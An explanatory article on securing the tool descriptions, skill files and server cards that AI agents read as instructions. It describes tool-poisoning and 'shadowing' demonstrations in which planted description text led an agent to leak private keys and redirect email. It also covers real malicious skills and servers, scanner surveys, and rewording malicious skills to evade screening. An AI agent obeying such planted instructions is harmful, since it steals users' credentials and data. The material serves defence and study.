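# Securing the tool descriptions, skill files and server cards that AI agents read as instructions

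## What an agent reads as instructions, and who can change it

An AI agent is a language model that can act through other software, for example to search a database, send an email or edit a file. The model itself only reads and writes text. An application around it, called the host, gives it text to read, checks its output for requests to use a tool, and passes each request to the program that carries it out. Someone must first tell the model in words which tools exist and what they are for. Often this is the third party that published the tool, a company or volunteer the user has never dealt with.

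An instruction artifact ("artifact" for short) is text that an agent loads and treats as guidance. Tool descriptions are the most familiar kind. Skill files contain written procedures for particular types of task, and server cards list where a tool server is and what it offers. All of this text can reach the model in the same stream as the user's request, and models cannot reliably tell which sentences come from someone entitled to give instructions. So anyone who can write an artifact, or change it later, has some control over what the agent does. Software engineers know this as a supply chain problem, because a program depends on the honesty of everyone who can publish a new version of the code libraries it uses. For an agent, the outside component may be English text rather than code.

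### From connection to tool call

AI applications usually get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for listing and calling tools offered by outside servers. An MCP server can be a program on the user's computer or a service on the internet. The maintainers released a new revision of the standard on 28 July 2026 and reported in the announcement that the main development kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

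Suppose a user wants an assistant to book a meeting, and the host knows of an MCP server for a calendar service. The exchange runs like this:

1. The host contacts the server. It may first ask which protocol versions and features the server supports, but it can skip that question.
2. The host requests the tool list. The server returns an entry for each tool, with a name, usually a description in plain language, and an input schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the inputs the tool accepts. An entry can also carry a display title, icons, an output schema and "annotations", which are hints about how the tool behaves.
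3. The host puts these entries into the model's context, meaning the text the model has in front of it as it writes.
4. The model reads the user's request, picks a tool and writes out a call with the inputs filled in.
5. The host sends the call to the server. The server runs its own code and returns a result, which the host adds to the context, and the model carries on from there.

The descriptions enter the model's context at step 3, before the model has chosen any tool, so a tool that nobody calls can still influence the model. At step 5 the host sees only the result. A remote server's code runs on somebody else's machine, where neither the user nor the host can inspect it.

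Good descriptions also normally include guidance for the model. The tools chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification gives the example of a server that keeps shopping baskets. The server's author should state in the description how long a basket lasts, so that the model can take this into account when it creates one. A reviewer therefore has to judge whose interests the instructions in a description serve, and can't reject it merely because it contains them.

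### What the user approves, and what happens when the list changes

The Model Context Protocol specification uses MUST for binding requirements and SHOULD for recommendations. Nearly everything about user approval in its tools chapter is a SHOULD. A human should be able to refuse a tool call. The host should make clear which tools the model can see, show when one runs, ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, and display the inputs before sending them. Each host can decide how to design this, since "the protocol itself does not mandate any specific user interaction model".

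Some hosts ask for the user's approval when the user first adds a server, and many ask again when the model is about to call a tool. A user can give both approvals without reading the full description that the model reads. Hosts are required to treat a server's annotations, such as a label saying that a tool is harmless, as untrusted unless the server is trusted.

The protocol explicitly allows the tool list to change after approval. When the list changes, a server that has declared support for change notices should send one to every client that has opened a stream for them. Since July 2026, clients have had to opt in to these notices by type. List results now also carry a freshness time, during which a client may reuse its stored copy instead of fetching the list again. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, documentation for the Python development kit, this value is only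 a declaration by the server, which clients may ignore. The kit sets it to zero by default.

Both mechanisms help an honest server keep its clients up to date, but a dishonest server can change a description without sending a notice. The host will then find out only if it fetches the list again and compares it with the old copy. These rules don't require the host to go back to the user if it finds a difference.

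The July revision made several other changes that affect security. It removed the opening handshake and the option to keep a session going between client and server, and each request now carries its own version and capability information (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Any machine that runs a service can therefore handle any request. This makes large services easier to operate, but two calls to the same tool may reach different machines, and a client cannot check that both run the same code.

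Servers are no longer allowed to vary their tool lists from one connection to the next, and they should return tools in a fixed order so that reordering doesn't look like a change. A list may still depend on the credentials in the request, which lets a server hide tools that a user has no right to call. A security reviewer and an employee with different accounts may therefore receive different lists from a server that follows every rule, and a malicious server can ignore the rules altogether.

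Servers should also identify themselves in each result. This identification is weak, because each server supplies its own name and, according to the specification, names may not be unique. Another addition puts the tool's name in a header of each web request, so a company's gateway can allow or block the request without opening the message. A gateway that checks only the name will not detect changes to the tool's description.

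The next revision is due on 30 March 2027. The roadmap from Model Context Protocol (2026) includes support for ETags, labels that web servers attach to a version of a document so that clients can tell when it has changed. Because the server issues the label, ETags would make honest changes easier to spot but would not stop a dishonest server from changing a document and keeping the old label.

### How an agent finds, loads and follows a skill

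A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts and reference material, built around a file named SKILL.md. Microsoft's *Agent Skills* lists expense policies, legal workflows and data analysis as typical contents. The format is an open specification, so the same skill can work in different companies' products. A user or an administrator typically installs a skill from a registry (a public catalogue) or copies it from a code repository.

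Agents load skills in stages to save room in the context. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* explains that the agent starts with only the name and description of each installed skill. These go into the system prompt, the standing text that precedes the conversation. Mintlify, a documentation company, puts them at roughly 50 to 200 words per skill. When the model judges that a skill fits the current task, it reads the whole SKILL.md file. Longer skills keep some of their material in other files, which the agent opens as needed.

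The agent uses the short description to decide when to read the rest. Someone who reads only that description in a catalogue sees very little of what the agent will follow. The scripts and extra files may matter more than either.

A skill file is text and has no permissions of its own. The agent carries out its steps with whatever access the host has already granted, which on a personal computer can include the user's files, logged-in accounts and command line. If the skill comes with a script and the agent runs it, the script runs wherever the agent does, with the same access unless the host restricts it. The code behind a remote MCP tool, by contrast, runs on the publisher's machine and receives only what the agent sends. An MCP server installed on the user's own computer runs locally and, like a skill's script, has the same access as the agent unless the host restricts it.

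The two channels have recently begun to merge. Skills over MCP, an official MCP extension, lets an agent discover and read skills directly from a server. The Model Context Protocol index of proposals lists it as Final. A skill delivered this way need not be stored on the user's disk, and the server's operator can change its text between requests. Like every MCP extension, Skills over MCP is off by default, so developers have to turn it on.

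### Server cards

A server card is a small file that describes an MCP server to software that has not yet connected to it. Its purpose, according to Model Context Protocol's *Server Card Charter*, is to "facilitate discovery and usage of MCP servers". In Model Context Protocol's *MCP Server Cards (Experimental Extension)*, an early description of the format, a card states the server's name, version and description, and can link to its website and source code. It can also list the addresses where the server accepts connections and the protocol versions it supports at each.

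A server card omits the server's tools by design. The client requests the tool list after connecting, as in step 2 above. Someone who reviews a card therefore sees the server's stated name and where to reach it, but none of the tool descriptions that will later enter the model's context.

The format is no longer a draft, though it began as one, SEP-2127 (Specification Enhancement Proposal 2127), and many guides still describe it that way. *MCP server card*, documentation from Lumar, a company that tests how well websites work for AI agents, dates its final acceptance to 6 October 2026 and the extension's Beta stage to 27 October. Under Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions*, a Beta extension can still change in ways that break existing software, though such changes should be rare and announced in advance. To reach the Stable stage, an extension needs a conformance test, and a client and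 server that were built independently and work together.

The location where clients should look for a server card has changed more than once. The experimental version used a fixed path in a site's `.well-known` directory, a conventional place for machine-readable files, and MCP Playground's *MCP Server Cards* gave a slightly different filename in the same directory. The accepted version reserves the server's MCP address followed by `/server-card`, though publishers may use other locations. According to Lumar, the working group considered the `.well-known` directory but did not recommend it. Lumar also found no published measurement of how many servers have a card.

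Of the artifacts discussed so far, a server card gives the model the least to read, but it can determine which server the host connects to. Anyone who can edit the card can point clients to a different server, whose tool list then enters the model's context. A signature on the card could expose such an edit if clients check it.

### The demonstration that named tool poisoning

On 1 April 2025, Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer of the security company Invariant Labs published *MCP Security Notification*, in which they coined the term "tool poisoning" for hiding an attacker's instructions from the user inside a tool's description.

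They first built a tool that appeared to do simple arithmetic and connected it to Cursor, a popular coding agent. The tool's description also instructed the model to collect private files from the user's computer and pass their contents to the tool. The agent did so, and the files included access keys and a configuration file of the sort that holds credentials for other services. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation window shortened the inputs and did not show the stolen material.

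In the second experiment, Invariant Labs connected an agent to two servers, a trusted one that could send email and a malicious one with another arithmetic tool. The malicious tool's description contained instructions to handle the email tool differently. When the user asked the agent to email a named recipient, it sent the email to the attacker instead. Invariant Labs called this "shadowing". The attack only required the malicious tool's description to be in the agent's context. The agent didn't have to call that tool, so a log of tool calls would have listed only the trusted one.

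The same notice described the "rug pull", in which a server presents a clean description, waits for the user's approval and then changes the description. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer compared this with attacks on public code registries such as the Python Package Index. They recommended that hosts show users the full descriptions, check them against a stored fingerprint, and put stricter barriers between servers.

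These attacks were staged against one product with prepared tools, and the notice gives no success rate, so they don't show how often such attacks happen or how a different model would respond. They do show that text from an outside server can change what an agent does with the user's files and with somebody else's tool. The specification now recommends showing tool inputs before a call, which addresses the weakness in that confirmation window.

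### Digests and signatures

The fingerprint that Invariant Labs recommended is called a digest or hash. It is a short string computed from a file by a fixed public procedure. SHA-256, a widely used procedure, produces a digest that is 64 characters long in the usual notation, whatever the file's length. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 digest. A host can therefore store the digest of the description a user approved and compare it with the digest of the description it receives each time the server sends the list.

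A digital signature links a file to the person or organisation that signed it. The publisher has a matching pair of keys, a private key kept secret and a public key made available to others. The publisher's software uses the private key to compute a signature over the file (normally over its digest). Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. If someone alters the file afterwards, the check fails.

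Matching digests show that a text hasn't changed, and a valid signature shows which key signed it, but neither shows whether the text is safe. An attacker can sign a poisoned description with their own key or with one stolen from a publisher. Digests and signatures also cover only the bytes they were computed from. If a skill file contains a link, its digest covers the link's text but not the page it points to.

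### Four cases

An artifact can do harm in four ways that matter for choosing a defence. They differ in what changes after approval and who can change it.

In the simplest case, *the text is harmful from the start*. The author wrote it that way, or someone inserted the harmful passage before review, and the user or reviewer approved it by mistake. The author controls the content, and only the person who approves or rejects it has any other power over the outcome. A mistaken approval has lasting effects because any control that compares later versions with the approved one will keep accepting the harmful text, and may even raise an alarm when the author removes it.

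Alternatively, *the text changes after approval*, as in the rug pull that Invariant Labs described. The operator of a remote MCP server can change its text at any time, as can anyone who breaks into the operator's systems. For a skill or server that the user has installed, the change normally arrives with an update, so it can come from anyone able to publish a new version: the maintainer, someone who has stolen the maintainer's password, or the people who run the registry. Programs on the user's own machine with permission to write to the skill folder can also change a skill. In every case the digest changes, so a host that stored the old digest can detect the change.

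Sometimes *the text stays fixed but something it links to or depends on changes*. A skill file might tell the agent to follow the current instructions on a certain web page, or its script might download the latest version of a code library. A server card might give an address on a domain whose owner lets the registration lapse. Whoever runs the page, maintains the library or buys the domain then has control. That person may be a stranger to both the skill's author and its user, so an honest author's skill can turn harmful without any change to the digest of the approved file.

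A rug pull is hardest for the user to see when *the text stays fixed but the server behaves differently*. The harm comes after approval, but every description the agent reads is identical to the approved one. A tool that sends email could start keeping a copy of every message. A search tool could start returning false results or results that contain instructions to the model, which enter the context just as descriptions do. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that hosts validate results before passing them to the model, and a host can check them against the tool's output schema if the tool has one. That check covers only the format of the result, so a false price in the right format would pass.

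Here the server's operator has control, as does anyone who has broken into the server and any outside service it relies on for its answers. If the server runs on the user's own computer, the user can keep a copy of the program and check that it hasn't changed, although a program that fetches data or instructions from elsewhere can still change its behaviour. With a remote server, the user has no copy to check. The operator can replace the code between calls or run different code for different customers, and the answers are the only evidence the host receives.

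## Judging the threat from incidents and surveys

Attackers have been using agent tools and instruction artifacts against real users since at least September 2025. Public evidence comes from incident reports, mostly by companies that sell protection, and from surveys that scan large numbers of servers or skills. The incident reports describe what attackers did but rarely how many people they harmed. The rates in the surveys range from zero to 26%, mainly because the surveys count different things in different places.

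### Tools and skills that turned harmful later

Postmark-mcp was an MCP server that let an agent send email through Postmark, a commercial mail service. Its developer had copied the code from Postmark's own repository and published it under the same name on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, found that fifteen versions had worked normally before version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to a server the developer controlled. Koi called postmark-mcp the first malicious MCP server seen in the real world.

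The fifteen clean releases took only about two days, so they were not a long record of good conduct. The developer uploaded the package on 15 September 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025), and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, followed on 26 September.

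The package had 1,643 downloads in total. Koi suggested that about 300 organisations might have been affected, losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day between them. It based this on 1,500 downloads a week, an assumption that a fifth were in active use, and a guess at how many emails each organisation sent. Koi acknowledged that this was guesswork, and none of these numbers is a count of victims.

According to Koi's timeline, only the copying line changed in version 1.0.16. An agent would therefore have read the same tool descriptions before and after, so this is a real example of behaviour changing while the text stayed fixed. But users installed the package on their own machines, so the new version had a different digest, and Koi's scanner could examine the new code.

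A campaign in July 2026 did something similar with skills. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces it on skills.sh, a public registry that the software company Vercel runs. The attacker cloned the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a look-alike name, and the clone included Paperclip's genuine skills. It then went as follows:

- On 5 July the registry showed its first installs of the copied skills. The skill files were still clean.
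- On 6 July the attacker put malicious code elsewhere in the repository but left the skill documents alone.
- On 11 July the attacker added a setup document in seven places. It told agents to download and run a program that collected passwords and access keys. The skills reached eighth place on the registry's trending list the same day.
- On 1 August Zenity Labs noticed the skills, which were still trending. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of its report.

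The main skill files still described legitimate tasks and directed the agent to the setup document only when Paperclip needed installing. A reviewer who read only SKILL.md would therefore have missed the harmful instruction. The program was on the attacker's server, so the attacker could replace it without editing the document.

By 2 August the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs across the family, but Zenity Labs does not know how many victims there were. The total adds up the install counts of several skills that shared a repository and referred to one another, and several of those counts were near 300,000. If most people installed the skills together, there were closer to 300,000 separate installations than 1.7 million. Even that figure would count a machine twice if it installed the skills twice, and it would include agents that never opened the setup document.

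The same attacker also published two malicious packages on the Python Package Index that month. Researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within one hour, while the poisoned skills stayed up for about three weeks. In this case at least, detection was much faster on an established code registry than on a skill registry.

Zenity Labs found the campaign while running skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment for observing software. In its wider announcement, Zenity (2026) reported dozens of malicious skills in public registries, including one that had been installed more than 250,000 times over several months without being detected. Zenity's *AI Total* gives the number of skills tested only as "thousands", so the proportion that were malicious can't be calculated. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* points out that Zenity sells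 agent security and that its free scanning tool also serves as marketing. However, the removals by Vercel and GitHub support Zenity's account of the Paperclip skills.

### Artifacts that were harmful from the start

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people connect to their email, calendars and messaging accounts. Its users share skills through a community marketplace called ClawHub. In early 2026 Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found that 341 (11.9%) were malicious. Koi attributed 335 of them to a single campaign.

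Most of the campaign's skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, video utilities or software updaters. Their documentation looked professional, but its "prerequisites" section included instructions to install a program that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Two of the six skills outside the campaign hid their harmful code inside a market search feature that appeared to work, so that ordinary use would trigger it.

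The attackers uploaded malicious skills in bulk. OpenSourceMalware, which tracks malicious packages, recorded 28 published on 27–29 January and another 386 between 31 January and 2 February. ClawHub was also growing fast. By 16 February, Koi's count of malicious skills had more than doubled to 824, but their share had fallen to about 7.7% of more than 10,700 skills.

Other counts of the same episode vary. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites Bitdefender's estimate that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed from the first few weeks were malicious. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of at least 1,184 skills. A percentage for ClawHub is hard to interpret without its date, since a few days of uploads by one group could change it by several points.

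Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex read a file named AGENTS.md in the folder where they start and treat it as instructions for the work there. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes a harmful AGENTS.md file found in October 2026 in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. No registry had distributed the file, and nobody had approved it. It looked like engineering notes, but it led the agent to try to install a known malicious package. Forever Security's software blocked the installation before any code ran.

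Forever Security found the AGENTS.md file on one machine, and how it got there is unknown. To test one possible route, its researchers built a web page that could save a file of that name to the Downloads folder without asking, and showed that agents would then follow it. Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts, according to VPNLab's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026). Forever Security's opening summary combines the discovery and the test, as if it had caught a website planting the file. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, keeps the two separate and advises against starting an agent in Downloads or any other folder the user does not control.

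Many companies could still be exposed. Forever Security reports that about half its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. Its customers are not a random sample of companies, though, and the only confirmed incident was a blocked installation.

### How often entries in the MCP registry change

Two of these attacks depended on changing the artifact after people had begun to trust it. Honest publishers also change their artifacts, and the more often they do, the more alerts a defender has to sort through.

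Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected every entry in the official MCP registry in August 2026. There were 21,643 servers with 72,606 version records. For the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version, Kraishan compared each version with the next:

- 51.1% had changed their description, their software packages or the addresses of their remote servers.
- 40.6% had made at least one change that Kraishan calls silent, meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed.
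- 370 servers, or 4.2%, had moved a remote address to a different host while keeping their name in the registry.

"Silent" changes are less sinister than they sound, because the term covers any rewritten description, and 3,242 of the 8,900 servers had rewritten theirs. The 370 moves matter more for security, because an attacker who took over a server entry could redirect its users in the same way. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine migrations, but clients cannot use the registry to tell a migration from a takeover.

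Servers that made silent changes also had nearly three times the odds of a high-severity finding in Kraishan's code scan. Kraishan does not claim that one causes the other and suggests that careless maintenance may explain both. Across all scanned servers, popularity, measured by GitHub stars, had essentially no correlation with the number of findings.

None of the registry's 72,606 records contains a tool definition, because the registry's format has no place for one. Each record has a short description of the server, but a user can't check the registry to see whether the tool descriptions that the model will read have changed since approval.

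Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, observed the same registry 120 times between 30 April and 28 July 2026, covering 19,099 servers. Of the 18,748 servers observed often enough to judge, 75.2% never changed their entry, and the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes.

Bharti found that 11.9% of servers changed within 30 days, and that 3.3% changed their description text. On a typical day 1.47% of entries changed. If those changes had fallen on servers chosen at random each day, the 30-day share would have been 1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰, or 35.8%. The measured share was lower because many of the changes came from the same servers.

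The figures of 51.1% and 11.9% exaggerate the difference between the two studies. Kraishan's 51.1% excludes every server with only one version. The same 4,547 changed servers make up 21% of the whole registry. In Bharti's data, 24.8% of servers changed at least once in 89 days. The studies cover different periods, and Bharti counted a change in any field of the entry, but both suggest that between a fifth and a quarter of servers had changed their entries.

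Bharti also tested picking the servers that have changed most often when reviewers can recheck only a few. Rechecking the top 5% would catch about 20% of the already known servers whose descriptions changed next, but only about 10% of all servers with changed descriptions, because roughly half of those were new arrivals with no history. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its digest changes and sweeping the whole registry at regular intervals.

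Of the 18,543 current verdicts from Bharti's scanner, 747 applied to descriptions that publishers had since replaced. In 379 of those cases, the text was already out of date when the scanner checked it, because the scanner was reading an old copy of the registry.

Bharti's descriptions are the registry's own summaries, which are limited to 100 characters. Tool definitions seem to change far more. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents cope with changing servers, compared the first and latest versions of the servers it followed. Developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. A host that warned its user about every such change would raise many alarms over ordinary maintenance.

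### Looking for poisoned tool descriptions

Kraishan also scanned source code, which was available for 14,353 of the 21,643 servers. The scanner used 31 text patterns to look for eight kinds of problem, including hidden instructions in tool descriptions. It flagged at least one high-severity problem in 11.1% of servers.

Pattern scanners raise many false alarms, so Kraishan checked 294 of the findings by hand. Of these, 165 were real, which gives a precision (the share of findings that are correct) of 0.56. Precision varied widely by type, from 0.93 for software dependencies without a fixed version to 0.17 for command injection, a flaw that lets outsiders run commands on the server. Kraishan then corrected each result separately:

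corrected share = (servers flagged ÷ servers scanned) × precision

The most common problem was that servers accepted network connections without proper authentication. The scanner flagged this in 9.57% of servers, but its precision was 0.71, meaning that about 71% of the flags were correct, so the corrected share is 6.8%. The same correction lowers the share for command injection from 1.06% to 0.18%. After correction, about 7.6% of servers had a high-severity weakness. One person did all the hand-checking, so the precision figures depend on that person's judgement.

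The scanner found no tool poisoning in any of the 14,353 servers. Kraishan calculates from this that the true rate of overt poisoning is probably below 0.027%, or about one server in 3,700. That estimate is too confident, because the scanner looked for poisoning in tool definitions that it extracted from the source code, and it extracted them from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. With 4,238 as the denominator, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 0.09%, or one in 1,100.

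Even the looser limit applies only to poisoning that resembles the published demonstrations. Kraishan acknowledges that the patterns would miss disguised instructions. The study also ran no servers, so it cannot rule out a server that sends clients text that differs from its public code. It does make it unlikely that crude tool poisoning of the kind Invariant Labs demonstrated is common in the official registry.

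### Counting malicious skills

Two studies with similar names describe skills very differently, although both drew on the same two catalogues, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined 31,132 skills and found at least one security weakness in 26.1% of them. Li and colleagues quote the same percentage for 42,447 skills, but 42,447 was the count before the researchers removed duplicates and filtered the collection. Only 11.5% of the 31,132 skills came with scripts. The rest contained only instructions, so a scanner built for program code would have nothing to examine in most skills.

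*Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how many skills were actual attacks, starting with 98,380 skills in January 2026. A pattern scan, with help from a language model for the written instructions, flagged 4,287. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated container baited with fake passwords and keys, and 762 behaved suspiciously. Two researchers then independently reviewed the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection. One group or person made 54.1% of the 157, mostly by impersonating well-known brands.

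Liu and colleagues identified 632 harmful elements in these skills, with 84.2% in the text of SKILL.md files and only 8.5% in executable code. The catalogues removed 147 of the 157 skills within 30 days of the researchers' report.

The true number of malicious skills is probably higher than 157. Each test run lasted at most 60 seconds, and a malicious skill could delay its attack until after that. When the researchers re-examined 413 flagged skills that had passed the test, they judged 1.9% to be attacks they had missed. Another 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired during the test. These triggers are not necessarily malicious, but there were so many that the true number could be well above 157. The researchers also never ran the 94,093 skills that the first scan had cleared.

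A larger, later survey by the security company ESET found a similar order of magnitude. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports that ESET analysed about 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026. It considered about 25,000 suspicious and more than 3,000 malicious, or roughly one in 300.

### Why the figures differ

| Source | Examined | Counted | Share |
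|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 14,353 MCP servers | Overt tool poisoning | 0% |
| Kraishan | 14,353 MCP servers | High-severity weakness, corrected | about 7.6% |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 skills | Any weakness | 26.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills | Confirmed malicious | 0.16% |
| ESET, in Expert Insights | about 900,000 skills | Malicious | about 0.3% |
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 ClawHub skills | Malicious | 11.9% |
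| Koi, 16 February | over 10,700 ClawHub skills | Malicious | about 7.7% |

A skill can contain a weakness without being an attack. A skill that reads a password from the computer's settings may be stealing it or may just need it to log in to a service, and the code that a pattern scanner checks is the same in both cases. Only 3.7% of the skills that Liu and colleagues flagged in their first scan were confirmed as attacks. Most of the skills that behaved suspiciously but passed human review were legitimate tools, such as password managers and programs for security testing. The 26.1% figure is therefore best read as the share of skills that deserve a closer look.

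Where researchers look matters as much. The official MCP registry ties each server's name to a GitHub account or a verified web domain, which makes it harder to pose as somebody else. But ClawHub let one campaign publish hundreds of skills within days, and the impostor postmark-mcp spread through npm. So a clean result for the official registry is weak evidence about the other places where people find tools.

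Scanners also miss text that doesn't look like an attack. The ClawHub and skills.sh attackers both wrote instructions to install a required program, which legitimate skills can also contain. Whether such an instruction is harmful depends on what the program does. Running the skill can reveal this, but only if the harmful part runs during the test.

Timing affects all these surveys. A scan of the Paperclip copies on 5 July would have correctly found clean skill files, but the same entries were malicious a week later.

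A user's chance of picking a malicious skill depends on how visible and popular the malicious ones are, as well as on their share of the catalogue. A few near the top of a list can reach more people than thousands that nobody installs. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* puts the number of skills on skills.sh at more than a million, and many may have hardly any users. The Paperclip copies were on the trending list, where people looking for a skill would see them.

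None of the surveys measures how often a remote server starts to behave differently while its text stays the same. Kraishan read code and registry records. Bharti compared registry entries and warns that such a server would be counted among the 75.2% that "never changed". The only incident here that fits this pattern, postmark-mcp, was discovered because it was a package whose code outsiders could read. If it had been a remote service, its users might have learned of the copying only from a leak, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence of how many there are.

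## Reviewing an artifact before approval, and what review misses

A registry can review a skill before listing it, and a company can review a skill or server before its employees use it. Users do a quick review whenever the host prompts them to approve something. To decide whether the agent should trust an artifact, reviewers can read its text, scan it for known warning signs, use a second language model to judge it, compare the text with the code it describes, or run the artifact in isolation and watch what it does.

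### Five ways to examine an artifact

A reviewer can check whether each instruction in an artifact makes sense for the task. A skill that summarises email needs to read the inbox, but it has no obvious reason to open the user's saved passwords. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026 a team used automated scans and human review to check 3,984 skills and confirmed 76 malicious payloads. But by early that month publishers were adding several hundred skills a day, which Snyk considers too many to review manually.

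A pattern scanner compares an artifact's files with a list of warning signs, such as commands that download and run a program, passwords stored in the code, or phrases that often appear in attacks on language models. Registries can run this check on every skill, but it doesn't distinguish between different uses of the same phrase. In *AI Agent Skills*, the security company Safety reports that its own detector flagged a skill's warning to users as an attack because the warning quoted one.

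In *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, Churchill (2026) describes a similar experience with SkillSpector, a scanner from NVIDIA. Churchill used only the scanner's pattern checks to test the 53 skills in use at a small firm. SkillSpector flagged 39 and recommended against installing 15, almost all of them official plugins from the companies that made the firm's agents. If the firm had let the scanner block installations automatically, it would have lost much of its standard toolkit.

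A second language model can read for meaning and check whether a skill's requests fit its purpose. Safety reports that its false alarm rate fell below 5% once a model re-examined the flagged skills. The weakness of this method is that the model must read text written by the person whose skill it is reviewing.

Comparing a tool's description with its code can expose behavior the description leaves out. For example, postmark-mcp contained a line that copied every email, and nothing in its description suggested this. Reviewers need the source code to make this comparison, and they need to know that it is the code that will run.

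In a trial run, reviewers install the artifact in a sandbox, often with fake passwords as bait, and record which files it opens and where it sends data. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, consider this the most accurate way to assess a skill's risk, but expensive to apply to a whole registry. A trial run also reveals only what the artifact does during that run.

A trial run is often the only way to check a remote server's behaviour before approval. It shows only how the server responded to the reviewer that day, and reviewers cannot catch changes the operator makes to the code afterwards.

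### What the reviewer sees

Rashidi (2026), in *An Approval-View Fidelity Gap Across Three Independent Server Implementations*, showed that the window in which a user approves a tool can omit instructions that the model still receives. VirusTotal, a company that runs a malware-scanning service, reports in *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) that attackers hide instructions from reviewers in real skills.

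Reviewers should work from the exact data the host will pass to the model, not from the host's display of it. They should also connect to the server with the same kind of account as its future users, since a server may send different tool lists to different accounts.

### Three scanners that rarely agree

A registry might add scanners to make up for the faults of one. Koc and colleagues tested how far three scanners agreed on 67,453 skills, almost every public skill on ClawHub on 31 May 2026. Koc works for the OpenClaw Foundation and several co-authors work for NVIDIA, so the team has ties to the registry and to one of the scanners.

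The three scanners look for different things. VirusTotal runs about seventy antivirus engines over a skill's files to find known malware. A static analyser searches the text and code for risky patterns. SkillSpector, run this time with its language model stage, checks what actions the instructions call for and how much power they give the agent.

At least one of the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, or 52.8% of the total. Of those, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and just 468 skills were flagged by all three. For any two scanners, the skills that both flagged made up at most 10.4% of the skills that either flagged.

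The 9.4% overlap between SkillSpector and VirusTotal makes their disagreement look somewhat worse than it is. SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills and VirusTotal only 5,225, so even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did, the overlap would have been 15.9% (5,225 ÷ 32,856). But Koc and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. It is 0 when two scanners agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. For the three pairs of scanners, it was between 0.045 and 0.082, so each pair agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance.

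ClawHub uses a language model to give each skill a final verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious, based on the scanners' results and information about the skill's origin. The table shows how often each scanner flagged the skills that received each verdict.

| Final verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Static analyser | SkillSpector | No scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
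| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

SkillSpector raised most of the concerns about suspicious skills but flagged only 14 of the 206 malicious ones. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206, mainly because the evidence against them was in program files, which antivirus engines are built to examine.

No simple voting rule works well on these numbers. If ClawHub blocked only the skills that all three scanners flagged, at least 192 of the 206 malicious skills would get through. If it blocked every skill that any scanner flagged, 50 malicious skills would still get through, and it would also block 15,273 skills with a clean verdict.

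These calculations treat the final verdict as correct, which Koc and colleagues warn against. The verdict comes from a model that was given the scanners' findings, so it isn't an independent test of them. The researchers suggest that people examine the disputed cases, but at ten minutes each, the 25,504 suspicious skills alone would take more than 4,000 hours, and the registry keeps growing.

Many disputed skills are hard to classify even for a careful reader. One suspicious skill came from a known OpenClaw maintainer and controlled a television device, as it promised, but it also accepted commands through channels that its documentation barely mentioned. Some clean skills had SkillSpector's highest risk score because they handled sensitive data, though they did so openly and for a good reason. SkillSpector's warnings about data leaving the computer were slightly more common among clean skills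 (1,196) than among suspicious ones (996).

### Wording that sways the gatekeeper

Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, tested whether an attacker could get a malicious skill past this kind of screening by changing only its text. They built a local imitation of ClawHub's process with a pattern scanner, a model judge and a VirusTotal scan. They used GPT-5 to write two malicious instructions for each of 47 real skills that had passed all three stages. After checking the instructions by hand, they had 94 malicious skills and uploaded none of them to a public registry.

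When the instructions were in plain language, the screening worked fairly well. It rated 68.2% of the skills malicious and the rest suspicious. Saha and colleagues model ClawHub's policy as blocking malicious skills but listing suspicious ones with a warning. Under that policy, about 32% of these skills would have stayed available.

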